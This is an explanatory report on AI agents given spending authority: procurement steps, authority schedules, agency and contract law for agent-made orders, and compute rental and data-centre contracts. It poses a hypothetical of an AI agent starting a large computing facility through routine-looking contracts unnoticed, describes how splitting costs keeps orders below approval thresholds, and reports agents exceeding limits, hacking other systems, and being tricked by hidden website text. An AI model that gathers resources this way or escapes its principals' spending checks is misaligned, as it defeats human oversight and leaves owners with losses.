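# AI agents with spending authority and the procurement of large computing facilities

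## What it means to give an AI agent spending authority

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as email, payment cards or cloud accounts. Spending authority is permission to commit someone else's money, within stated limits, without asking again. Employees have long had such authority. For example, a site manager may order timber up to a set amount but must ask head office for anything above it. In the 2020s some companies began to give a version of this authority to software, which searches for suppliers, negotiates terms and in a few cases completes the purchase. An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the principal pays for what the agent buys.

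An AI agent can buy compute, the processing capacity for AI work, which buyers usually count in chips, chip-hours or megawatts. A purchase can be as small as an hour on one rented chip or as large as a building full of servers with its own power supply. Buyers use ordinary contracts even for the largest projects, which raises the question of whether an AI agent could start a major computing facility through contracts that each look routine, and whether anyone responsible would notice. This is a hypothetical scenario rather than a reported event, and testing it against evidence requires knowing how an organisation buys things and when it can no longer back out of a purchase.

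### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a research team at an invented company needs eight servers. On 2 March the team files a request that states what it wants and which budget should pay for it. A buyer in the purchasing department looks for suppliers, usually starting with the company's list of vetted suppliers, and asks a few for quotes. The buyer then negotiates the price, delivery dates, warranty and cancellation terms. The best offer is $28,000 a server, or $224,000, plus three years of support at $12,000 a year, for a total of $260,000. Someone with enough authority approves that sum. On 30 March the buyer sends a purchase order, the document that fixes the goods, the price and the terms, and the supplier accepts it the same day.

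That acceptance is the step at which the company becomes committed. A commitment is a promise to pay that is hard to withdraw. Until 30 March the company could have dropped the whole thing and lost nothing except staff time, and this was still true after the approval, because approval is an internal act that the supplier may never hear about. Once the supplier has accepted the order, backing out means paying a cancellation charge or facing a claim for the supplier's losses. The exact moment can shift with the paperwork. If the supplier's quote was a firm offer, the purchase order itself may seal the contract, and if the two sides agree binding terms while they are still negotiating, the commitment arrives earlier than anyone in the approval chain expects. (Whether the person or software that said yes had the power in law to do so is a separate matter.)

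The company and the supplier then carry out the contract. The servers arrive on 15 May, and someone at the loading dock checks the number and condition of the boxes. The supplier sends an invoice. The accounts team compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, a check called a three-way match, and withholds payment if the price or quantity differs. Here both match, so in mid-June the company pays $236,000 for the servers and the first year of support. The other $24,000 falls due over the next two years.

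The first payment comes eleven weeks after the commitment, and until then the bank account shows no sign of the purchase. Under ordinary accrual accounting, a company records a debt to its supplier when the goods arrive, so in April the balance sheet shows neither the servers nor the money owed for them. Checks at the payment stage are good at catching an invoice for servers that never arrived, but they happen too late to stop the purchase. A cap on a payment card has the same weakness, since it limits what leaves the account this month but not what the company has promised to pay next year.

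Renting compute shortens the sequence. A person with the right login can request, order and receive a cloud server within about a minute, and the bill arrives at the end of the month. If that person selects a one-year or three-year term to get a discount, that click commits the company for the whole term.

### The authority schedule

Who had to approve the $260,000? Companies answer this in an authority schedule, a written table of who may approve what, up to which amount. They often call it a delegation-of-authority matrix. The invented company's schedule has three levels:

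| Approver | Commitments this person may approve |
|---|---|
| Team manager | Up to $20,000 |
| Head of department | Up to $250,000 |
| Finance director | Above $250,000 |

The servers alone cost $224,000, which is within the head of department's limit, but the support contract takes the total over it. Who must approve the purchase therefore depends on whether the company defines the amount as the price of the goods, the cost in the first year, or everything it would owe over the life of the contract. If the head of department reads it as the price of the goods, the finance director never sees this purchase. Real schedules tend to have more rows, and separate columns for commitments such as leases and guarantees. Companies usually pair them with separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests a purchase may not also approve it, confirm delivery and release payment.

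Organisations delegate spending authority because a finance director does not have time to approve every purchase, and the people closest to the work often know better what it needs. Approval limits reserve senior attention for the purchases where a mistake would cost the most. The company gets faster decisions and accepts that less senior staff will sometimes spend money badly, relying on the limits to keep each mistake small. Many small approvals can still add up to a large sum, so an organisation that wants to cap the total has to set a separate limit.

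Much the same reasoning brought software into purchasing. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated. Both sides lost something, but hiring enough human buyers to negotiate would have cost more than the better terms were worth, so Walmart gave the job to a chatbot. The account predates most of today's AI agents, but the economics it describes still apply to any company with many small suppliers.

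A schedule of spending authority written for people leaves a lot unsaid because people fill the gaps. A buyer who sees a price jump overnight will probably phone someone before ordering. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical automated system that doesn't check with anyone. It buys a commodity during a short price spike, slightly above the historical range but within the tolerance its owners programmed. The invoices differ from the expected cost by 12 percent. The supplier maintains that it received a valid order, but the buyer's procurement team disputes that the system had authority to buy at that price. Zhang, who works on supply-chain governance, wants companies to encode spending limits, approved suppliers, rules for substitutes and triggers for calling in a person before they let software place orders. The article is an opinion piece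 and offers no data on how often such disputes happen. But the example shows why a single dollar limit, which may be enough for a sensible head of department, is an incomplete description of what an AI agent may do.

### Recommending, preparing and committing

An AI agent's authority depends mostly on what it may do when it is time to place the order. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, a 2026 study by the consultancy BCG, divides deployments into three modes that fit the server purchase well.

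An AI agent that only recommends would compare the quotes and tell the buyer which one looks best, leaving every later decision and action to people. An AI agent that prepares an order for approval might also collect the quotes, bargain with the suppliers and fill in the purchase order. Nothing binds the company until a person approves the order, but that person is judging a package the AI agent put together, including its choice of which suppliers to approach. An AI agent that commits money alone sends the order itself, within limits the organisation has set, and people see the order only afterwards, if they check.

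Some companies already let AI systems negotiate with suppliers, with varying degrees of human oversight. In a *Harvard Business Review* article excerpted in MH&L News' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025), Elena Revilla of IE Business School and Maria Jesus Saenz of the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics describe companies moving step by step from AI-assisted to semi-autonomous to fully autonomous negotiation. According to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, the shipping company Maersk's AI system got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used semi-autonomous systems to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts. Walmart uses a fully autonomous system to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased,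 low-margin items without human approval.

An AI agent's spending authority depends on who or what gives the final approval, and the trade press can obscure how companies differ on this. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) groups Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that run AI negotiators at scale, and stresses that the terms are binding. They may well be, but a contract that a Maersk employee approved is just as binding as one that nobody at Walmart looked at. Walmart has been more guarded in public. Writing about its AI agents in general, not only those used for purchasing, it said it was still weighing which actions suit autonomous execution and where human approval remains essential (Walmart, 2025).

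A single AI agent can move between the three degrees. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent does this according to the size of the purchase. It receives a request and identifies the requester, amount, urgency and category. It looks up approved vendors, catalogue and contract terms, and the current budget, then checks whether its delegated authority covers the purchase. If the amount exceeds a threshold, or the request belongs to a class of exceptions, the AI agent stops and asks a person for approval. Otherwise it issues the purchase order on its own. Afterwards it records what it did and under which rule. In effect, the company has added a row for the AI agent at the bottom of its authority schedule. If that row set a limit of $5,000, the invented company's AI agent could order a replacement disk alone, but would have to prepare the order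 for the eight servers and send it to someone else for approval.

Koch and Wellbrock did not build or test this system, so their scenario is evidence about its design, not its behaviour. In one failure they imagine, the AI agent works from an out-of-date vendor record and sends a valid-looking purchase order to a supplier that is not on the approved list. The company had a rule against this, but did not apply the check when the agent sent the order, which is when it mattered.

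### How far companies had gone by 2026

The published figures seem to contradict each other. BCG surveyed more than 200 technology buyers and executives and concluded that most enterprises were piloting or had deployed agentic AI in technology procurement. In May, Gartner analyst Magnus Bergfors said that only a small minority of procurement functions were actively pursuing agentic AI (Gartner, 2026).

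Definitions probably account for much of the gap. BCG includes systems that only recommend, while Bergfors reserves the term "agentic AI" for several AI agents combined to automate wider workflows, which excludes a single AI agent with a bounded task. BCG also asked specifically about technology purchasing, where buyers are likely to be keener on new software than buyers of, say, office furniture. Both firms sell advice on the subject, though Bergfors, at least, was telling his audience to be sceptical of vendor demonstrations and of "agent-washing", which means selling ordinary automation as AI agents.

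The sources agree more on who decides. BCG found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. Its respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as the biggest organisational barrier (71 percent), and 53 percent cited accountability for what AI agents do. IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which AI creates the most value on structured work such as routing low-risk purchase requests, while procurement staff are still responsible for choosing suppliers and handling high-value exceptions.

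Broader surveys suggest that most purchasing departments are at an early stage with AI of any kind. The Hackett Group (2026), a consultancy that sells AI services, found 43 percent of procurement organisations actively pursuing AI deployment and 12 percent reporting large-scale use, mostly for contract management, market intelligence and the analysis of past spending, none of which commits money. The Chartered Institute of Procurement & Supply (CIPS), a professional body, asked people in the field to rate how effectively their organisation uses AI on a scale from 1 to 7. CIPS's *AI* (2026) gives the mean as 3.5. It also quotes a product marketer at the software vendor Integrity Next as claiming that virtually no procurement organisation has fully deployed agentic AI. This is a little easier to believe than most vendor claims, because a vendor has no obvious reason to play down the market.

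The most specific figure on AI agents that negotiate also comes from a vendor. Zycus, which sells procurement software, published a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders, conducted by the research firm Foundry, in which 82 percent were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them and 6 percent were already using agents this way. Even if the 6 percent is right, it doesn't measure how many companies let AI agents commit money alone, because an agent can negotiate a purchase and still leave the signature to a person, as at Maersk. Outside procurement, Gartner (2025) found that 15 percent of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous AI agents. That figure includes leaders who were only considering agents, many of whom will never deploy them, and the survey ran in May and June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

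AI agents that recommend or prepare purchases seem fairly common among large companies, at least as pilots. Agents that commit money on their own seem rare and mostly confined to cheap, frequent purchases like Walmart's. Renting compute by the hour fits that description fairly well, but buying eight servers does not.

Few large companies have fully defined when AI may operate autonomously and when a human must approve. Only 18 percent had done so in a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, conducted in March and April 2026 at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Gibson (2026), in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*, reports that this was the lowest figure among the seven preparations the survey covered. Many of the other 82 percent may have a partial rule, or no AI agent capable of placing an order. But if one of these companies does connect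 an AI agent to its ordering system, the working limit on what the agent can commit may be whatever the person who set up the software chose.

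## When a contract made by an AI agent binds its owner

A company that limits its AI agent to $5,000 an order has usually told its own staff about the limit, but not its suppliers. If the AI agent then signs for more, somebody has to take the loss. Who that is depends on contract law and on the law of agency, the rules on when one person's promise binds another. In the United States the company will usually have to honour the order unless the supplier knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. (The company is the AI agent's "owner" only in a loose sense. It puts the software to work, but normally rents it from a provider.)

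### How people bind a company

US courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. It is not binding on its own. Under the Restatement, a person becomes a legal agent when a principal shows that it wants that person to act on its behalf and under its control, and the person agrees.

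A legal agent has actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done towards them. An authority schedule is one way for the principal to express those wishes. A team manager with a $20,000 limit has actual authority to sign an $18,000 order and to do the small things that go with it, such as arranging delivery. This authority depends on what the manager reasonably believes when signing. If the finance director lowered the limit that morning and the manager read the email, the manager can no longer rely on the old limit.

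A manager has apparent authority when the supplier reasonably believes that the manager has authority and that belief comes from something the company did, such as giving the manager a job title or paying earlier orders that the same manager signed. The manager's own assurance isn't enough. But a limit that the company kept to itself doesn't reduce apparent authority, so a manager can bind the company to a contract that the company had forbidden. The usual justification is that the company can train, supervise and dismiss its managers, while the supplier can't read the authority schedule.

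A company can also approve an unauthorised contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It may do this in words or by conduct, such as keeping and using the goods, and the law then treats the contract as authorised from the start. To ratify, the company must know the material facts, accept the whole contract, and act before the supplier withdraws.

If the manager had neither kind of authority and the company refuses to ratify, the supplier can't enforce the contract against the company. The supplier can usually claim damages from the manager, who implied an authority that didn't exist.

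### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Only a person can be a legal agent under the Restatement. "Person" includes companies and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties, but current law gives software neither rights nor duties. The Restatement's official comments class computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences for its user are the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw it.

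The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) argues that a company can't escape an AI agent's contracts on the ground that the AI can't be a legal agent and so has no authority. The rule counts against the company, because an employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted on their own, but nobody can argue that about a tool. An order the AI agent sends is the company's own, much as a letter is the company's even if the printer garbled a figure.

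The comparison with a printer is strained. An AI agent that negotiates delivery dates is doing work that used to need a person, and its spending limit closely resembles an instruction to a junior buyer. A court could therefore apply the reasoning of apparent authority without calling the software a legal agent. For most purchases it would reach the same result as if it had treated the agent like a printer, because either way it would ask how a reasonable supplier would have understood the order, given how the company had behaved.

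### Statutes on contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, has been adopted by nearly every US state. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. The term is unfortunate because an electronic agent isn't a legal agent. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract.

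Under Section 14, a contract can be formed without a human mind on each side at the moment of agreement, but that section doesn't settle whose contract it is. Section 9 helps more with that question. It attributes an electronic message to a person if sending it was that person's act, and the drafters explain in their comments that people can act through their electronic agents. The drafters also expected programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them.

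Under UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction, if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. A company whose own program makes the error has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the hard question of whether the action is attributable to other law, mostly state law.

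In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model commercial laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only where a legislature enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated message is. If they haven't, it counts as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose. The other side can't rely on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A company therefore can't cancel an order merely by showing that it could not reasonably have expected its AI agent to place it.

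### What courts have decided

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading case on claims of mistake in trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange's own trading program off from outside prices, which left few offers on the platform. The platform then began closing some customers' positions automatically, which meant buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was on offer. It bought from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, when it had no market data. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

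Quoine argued that nobody would knowingly pay such a price, so B2C2 must have known that the buyers were mistaken. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote B2C2's software until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known or expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. It found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance, an international judge on the panel, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

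The majority's test suits programs that do only what somebody wrote down, and the judges stressed that the programs in the case were like this. An AI agent built on a language model chooses its steps as it goes. Its programmers may never have thought about servers or this supplier's prices, so a court would learn very little from what they knew. A later court might instead consider the knowledge of the employee who set the agent's goal and limits. Mance's test seems easier to apply to an AI agent, because the court doesn't have to identify one person whose knowledge counts.

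In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a new contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case is good evidence of how judges will receive the excuse that "the AI did it", though it offers little evidence about spending limits.

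The most important US ruling of 2026 on AI agents that shop concerns computer access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser used an AI agent to log into customers' Amazon accounts and place orders for them. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction in March. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking statutes it had relied on. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court as calling the AI agent "a tool, not a person" and explains that the judges regarded the customer, rather than Perplexity, as having accessed Amazon's servers.

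According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the person who directs the AI agent is responsible for the access. This fits the Restatement's view of software as an instrument, but the ruling is narrower than the headline. The judges relied partly on Comet sending its traffic through the customer's own device, so a court could rule differently on an AI agent that runs entirely on a provider's servers. The judges also left Amazon free to bring contract claims.

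In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that a company selling hiring software was the employer's legal agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, which can be sued, rather than its software. None of these decisions concerned a business order that exceeded an AI agent's limit.

### A $26,000 order under a $20,000 limit

Suppose the company in the server purchase example gives an AI agent a team manager's limit of $20,000. The company opens an account for the agent with a supplier of network equipment and pays for three orders, each between $12,000 and $24,000. A department head had approved the largest. The supplier never sees the authority schedule. The agent then orders $26,000 of switches, and the supplier accepts.

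An employee in this position would have had no actual authority for the order. The company also couldn't split the contract and honour only the first $20,000. The supplier would rely on apparent authority and probably win, because the company set up the account and paid the earlier bills, and $26,000 isn't far above its earlier purchases.

With an AI agent, the supplier can make the more direct argument that the company itself sent the order through its software. Under section 14 of UETA, a contract can be formed even if no human reviewed the terms, and section 9 supports treating the order as the company's act. The company owes the full $26,000 even if it proves that the AI agent misread its instructions, because the supplier couldn't have known what those instructions were.

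Suppose the switches arrive, the three-way match turns up no discrepancy and the accounts team pays. If someone with enough authority knows about the overrun and lets the company keep the switches, that removes any remaining doubt that the contract binds the company. Ratification strictly means approving another person's act, and the AI agent isn't a person, but a court could treat the company's conduct as its own acceptance of the deal.

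If the company refuses the goods instead, it may not owe the whole price. Under the sales law of most states, a supplier that resells the switches for $23,000 can claim the $3,000 difference and its extra costs. A supplier with plenty of stock may be able to claim the profit it lost on the sale.

Different facts would change who has to pay:

| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The account agreement required a named employee's signature above $20,000 | The company can refuse the order unless it has ratified it |
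| The AI agent typed ten times the quoted price, and the supplier noticed | The company can probably cancel for mistake |
| The supplier hid text on its website that tricked the AI agent into ordering more | The company can probably cancel for misrepresentation |
| The company withdrew the order before the supplier accepted it | No contract exists |
| The buyer was a US federal agency | The agency can probably refuse the order |

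The federal government is an exception because apparent authority generally doesn't bind it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer accepted an application from Idaho farmers after its local representatives told them that their wheat qualified, although the regulations excluded most of the crop. When drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held five to four that the insurer didn't have to pay. Anyone who deals with the government has to find out whether the official has actual authority, even if the official doesn't know its limits. The rule protects Congress's control over public money but leaves the loss with people who believed what an official told them. A supplier that took the $26,000 order from a federal AI agent would need to trace it to a contracting officer with enough authority, or persuade such an officer to ratify it.

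Private suppliers could be in a similar position if they could reliably check an AI agent's limit before accepting an order. The AI AGENT Act, Senate bill S. 5051, would help make this possible. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifiable delegation that has a defined scope and that the user can revoke. The firm expects disputes over liability when an AI agent exceeds its authorisation. If such standards came into wide use, a supplier that ignored a visible $20,000 limit would have trouble claiming that it reasonably believed the limit was $26,000.

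### Whether the owner should bear the whole loss

After paying the supplier, the company may want to recover some of the money from the business that built or sold the AI agent. This dispute is separate from the supplier's claim, and making that business share the loss doesn't require leaving the supplier unpaid.

The case for leaving the loss with the owner is that the owner chose to let software spend its money. The owner set the spending limit, issued the credentials, decided whether a person would review large orders, and keeps any savings. The developer may not know that the limit was $20,000. A clear rule that the owner bears the loss also gives the owner a reason to check orders before they go out, and avoids disputes over what happened inside the model.

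However, owners can't inspect or repair the model they rent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that developers alone control the design, training data and testing, yet use business contracts to push responsibility onto customers who have little ability to test or fix the model. Its examples are far more serious than an unwanted order of switches, but the point about control applies here too. If a provider's update makes an AI agent ignore spending limits it had obeyed for months, the provider is in a much better position than the owner to prevent the loss.

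More than one party will often be at fault. According to an article in the National Law Review, the risk may arise in the model, the application, the hosting or the customer's choice of permissions. The article argues that a vendor shouldn't market an AI agent as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for unauthorised actions. That seems fair. The owner should pay when it set a limit badly, and the provider should pay when it failed to enforce a limit as promised.

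The contracts AI providers offer tend to limit their liability for an agent's mistakes. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Other contracts cap what the customer can recover. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The bill comes to $100,000 instead of $1,000, although no single order exceeds $100. The law firm expects the customer to allege gross negligence by the provider to recover more than the cap allows. Gross negligence is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake.

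Customers might also sue the provider for negligence or product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, but that case followed the death of a teenager. When a defective product causes a business only financial loss, most states allocate the loss according to the contract between buyer and seller. An unwanted order causes this kind of loss, so the provider's terms will usually determine who bears it. A company with enough bargaining power should negotiate those terms before it gives the AI agent a budget.

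### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computer systems that summer. No human at the company had told the agents to hack anyone, and the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who would not look to the current law for such incidents.

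The bill would fill this gap by making both operators and developers liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

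That description does not cover an AI agent that merely spends too much. It would not cover the $26,000 order, or even a far larger one, as long as the AI agent used accounts that its owner had given it. The bill would matter if the AI agent broke into someone else's cloud account to get compute, but it would then address responsibility for the break-in and leave the owner's purchase contracts to ordinary law.

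The bill has not become law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported it as introduced, and Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes" on 9 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

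## How large computing facilities are bought and built through contracts

The contracts for a large computing facility are much like the earlier orders for servers and switches, but they are bigger, last longer and involve more parties. The buyer can rent compute that someone else has installed, or build a facility and fill it with chips. Many buyers combine the two, for example by leasing space in another company's building and installing their own servers there. A facility's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can draw. One megawatt (MW) would supply about 700 US homes, based on figures in The Indian Express, and the biggest facilities draw hundreds of megawatts.

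### Renting chips

Suppliers price rented compute by the GPU-hour, meaning one hour on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, an older chip still in heavy demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) sorts the market by length of contract. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent.)

The shortest rentals run from an hour to three months. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Some providers also sell fixed blocks of time, paid for in advance. According to an October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), Amazon's cloud business charged $5.97 per H100-hour for these blocks, and prices across more than 15 providers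 ranged from $1.49 to $6.98. At Amazon's price, an AI agent with a $5,000 limit could rent an eight-chip server for about four days.

Customers and cloud providers privately negotiate contracts lasting from three months to about three years. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. In April the middle half of prices ran from $2.10 to $2.70, apparently for the same term. Customers typically pay 25 percent in advance. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that upfront payments are often as high as 30 percent, and that cloud providers sometimes require a young company to find a guarantor, who will pay if the company can't.

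Renting 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 per chip per hour would cost about $1.3 million, with roughly $330,000 due at signing. A company that stopped needing them after four months would normally still owe rent for the other eight, though some renters have sublet their chips to recover part of the cost.

AI developers sign most of the longest contracts, which run for four or five years and cover 50 MW, 100 MW or more. SemiAnalysis estimates that 100 MW can power about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The supplier is often a neocloud, an independent company that buys chips and rents them out. It uses the signed contract to borrow the money for the hardware. Lenders may doubt that a young AI developer will still be paying in year five, so a hyperscaler (one of the giant cloud companies) sometimes signs as the neocloud's customer and resells the compute to the developer. The neocloud can then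 borrow more cheaply, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue for carrying the risk.

### Brokers and small suppliers

Besides the hyperscalers and the large neoclouds, hundreds of smaller firms have chips to rent. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes an opaque network of informal brokers, some of them shady, who advertise capacity on WhatsApp and Telegram. Every offer differs in chip, server, location and dates, so matching buyers with sellers is slow. New exchanges such as Compute Exchange list GPUs by location, rental period, price and availability. Large financial exchanges also want to offer futures on rental prices, which would protect buyers against price rises but would not supply any chips.

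An AI agent could message a hundred brokers in an afternoon and compare the replies, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the servers exist and work. San Francisco Compute, a company that vets data centres and rents out their capacity, sends its chief technology officer to inspect them. In rural America he found AI servers running in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. Arcee, an AI start-up, had secured both money and compute from one partner, but lost the deal when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule, a delay that a good contract would not have prevented.

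### Leasing data-centre space

A company that has its own chips can rent a place to run them. The landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and charges for each kilowatt the tenant reserves, whether or not the tenant uses it. In Northern Virginia, the largest US market, asking rents for 10 MW or more were $160 to $185 per kilowatt a month in the first half of 2026, according to *CBRE* (2026), a Data Center Frontier article on figures from the property company CBRE. The property company JLL (2026) put the average rent across North America at the end of 2025 at $141 per kilowatt a month for more than 20 MW and $201 for 250 kilowatts to 1 MW, excluding electricity.

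At the Virginia rents, 10 MW costs $19 million to $22 million a year. Leases in Phoenix average about seven years, and a lease of that length at the same rent would cost $134 million to $155 million, excluding electricity and servers. Landlords also increasingly set a minimum electricity charge. CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026) reports minimums of 60 to 85 percent of the reserved power, so a tenant with 10 MW and a 70 percent minimum pays for 7 MW even if its servers use only 2 MW.

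Landlords can be choosy because only 1.4 percent of the space in the main US markets is vacant. CBRE finds that they favour tenants with strong credit. Customers have already leased about 80 percent of the capacity under construction. In Atlanta, tenants lease ready-to-use buildings about a year before completion and custom ones about two and a half years before.

| Contract | Usual parties | Payment up front | Length | Wait for capacity | Cost of leaving early |
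|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand chips | Customer, cloud provider | Little or none | By the hour | Minutes, if any are free | None |
| Medium-term chip rental | Customer, cloud provider, sometimes a guarantor | Typically 25% | 3 months to 3 years | Up to about six months in March 2026 | Usually the remaining price |
| Long-term chip rental | AI developer, neocloud, lenders, often a hyperscaler | Negotiated, sometimes above 20% | 4 to 5 years | Months, or years if the site isn't built | Usually the remaining price |
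| Data-centre lease | Tenant, landlord, sometimes a guarantor | Depends on the tenant's credit | Several years | 1 to 2.5 years for a new building in Atlanta | Usually the remaining rent, less what a new tenant pays |

The costs of leaving are inferred from how such contracts normally work, and a particular contract may be less costly to leave. With so little vacant space, a landlord could probably replace a departing tenant quickly, which would reduce the loss.

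### Land, grid connection and permits

A developer building a large computing facility usually starts by buying an option on the land, which is the right to buy it later at an agreed price. If the project fails early, the developer loses little more than the option fee.

The grid connection takes longer. The developer applies to the electricity utility, pays for engineering studies and waits in a queue. Area Development reports that two to four years is now common in the core US markets, and CommercialSearch's *Data Center Industry Sets New Records* cites a JLL estimate of a national average of four years. In Texas, keeping a place in the queue takes so much capital that some investors now specialise in financing the deposits before construction begins.

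Local government can stop a project that has both land and power. CBRE describes community engagement as a constraint on par with getting electricity, because residents' objections and zoning delays have stalled projects across North America. In July 2026, New York's governor put a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 MW or more.

### Construction contracts

Under an engineering-procurement-construction (EPC) contract, the owner describes the facility it wants and one contractor designs it, buys the materials, builds it and hands it over ready to run. Design-build contracts are similar but give the owner more say over the design. Gilchrist and Sherwood, construction lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, note that the owner may also buy key systems itself.

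The alternative is for the owner to manage the project with help from a management firm, an arrangement called engineering, procurement and construction management (EPCM). The owner signs separate contracts with the designers, the equipment suppliers and each building trade, and the firm coordinates them. Bracewell (2026), a law firm, sees this as a good fit for experienced owners whose plans may change, since they can replace a supplier or revise the design without reopening a single contract that covers everything. But only the owner is accountable for the whole project, so the owner pays if, for example, the cooling design doesn't fit the building.

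The choice between an EPC contract and managing the project in-house affects who approves the spending, although the lawyers don't discuss this. An EPC contract for a 50 MW building would go to the board at almost any company. If the owner manages the same project, the cost is split among dozens of contracts for items such as steel, cabling and pumps, some of them small enough for a department head to approve.

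Data center construction in the United States and Canada costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW, excluding chips, according to a 2026 guide by the property company Cushman & Wakefield cited in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Our 50 MW building would cost between $445 million and about $1.2 billion. AI facilities probably fall in the upper part of the range, because their chips run hot enough to need liquid cooling. The consultancy Turner & Townsend estimated that such buildings cost 7 to 10 percent more, according to Global Construction Review (2025).

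Owners rarely commit to a whole campus at once. Gilchrist and Sherwood suggest a master agreement, which sets the general terms with a contractor, followed by a separate work authorisation for each phase. If the first phase goes badly, the owner doesn't authorise the second. The two sides will probably renegotiate the price for each phase, which can help or hurt the owner depending on the market.

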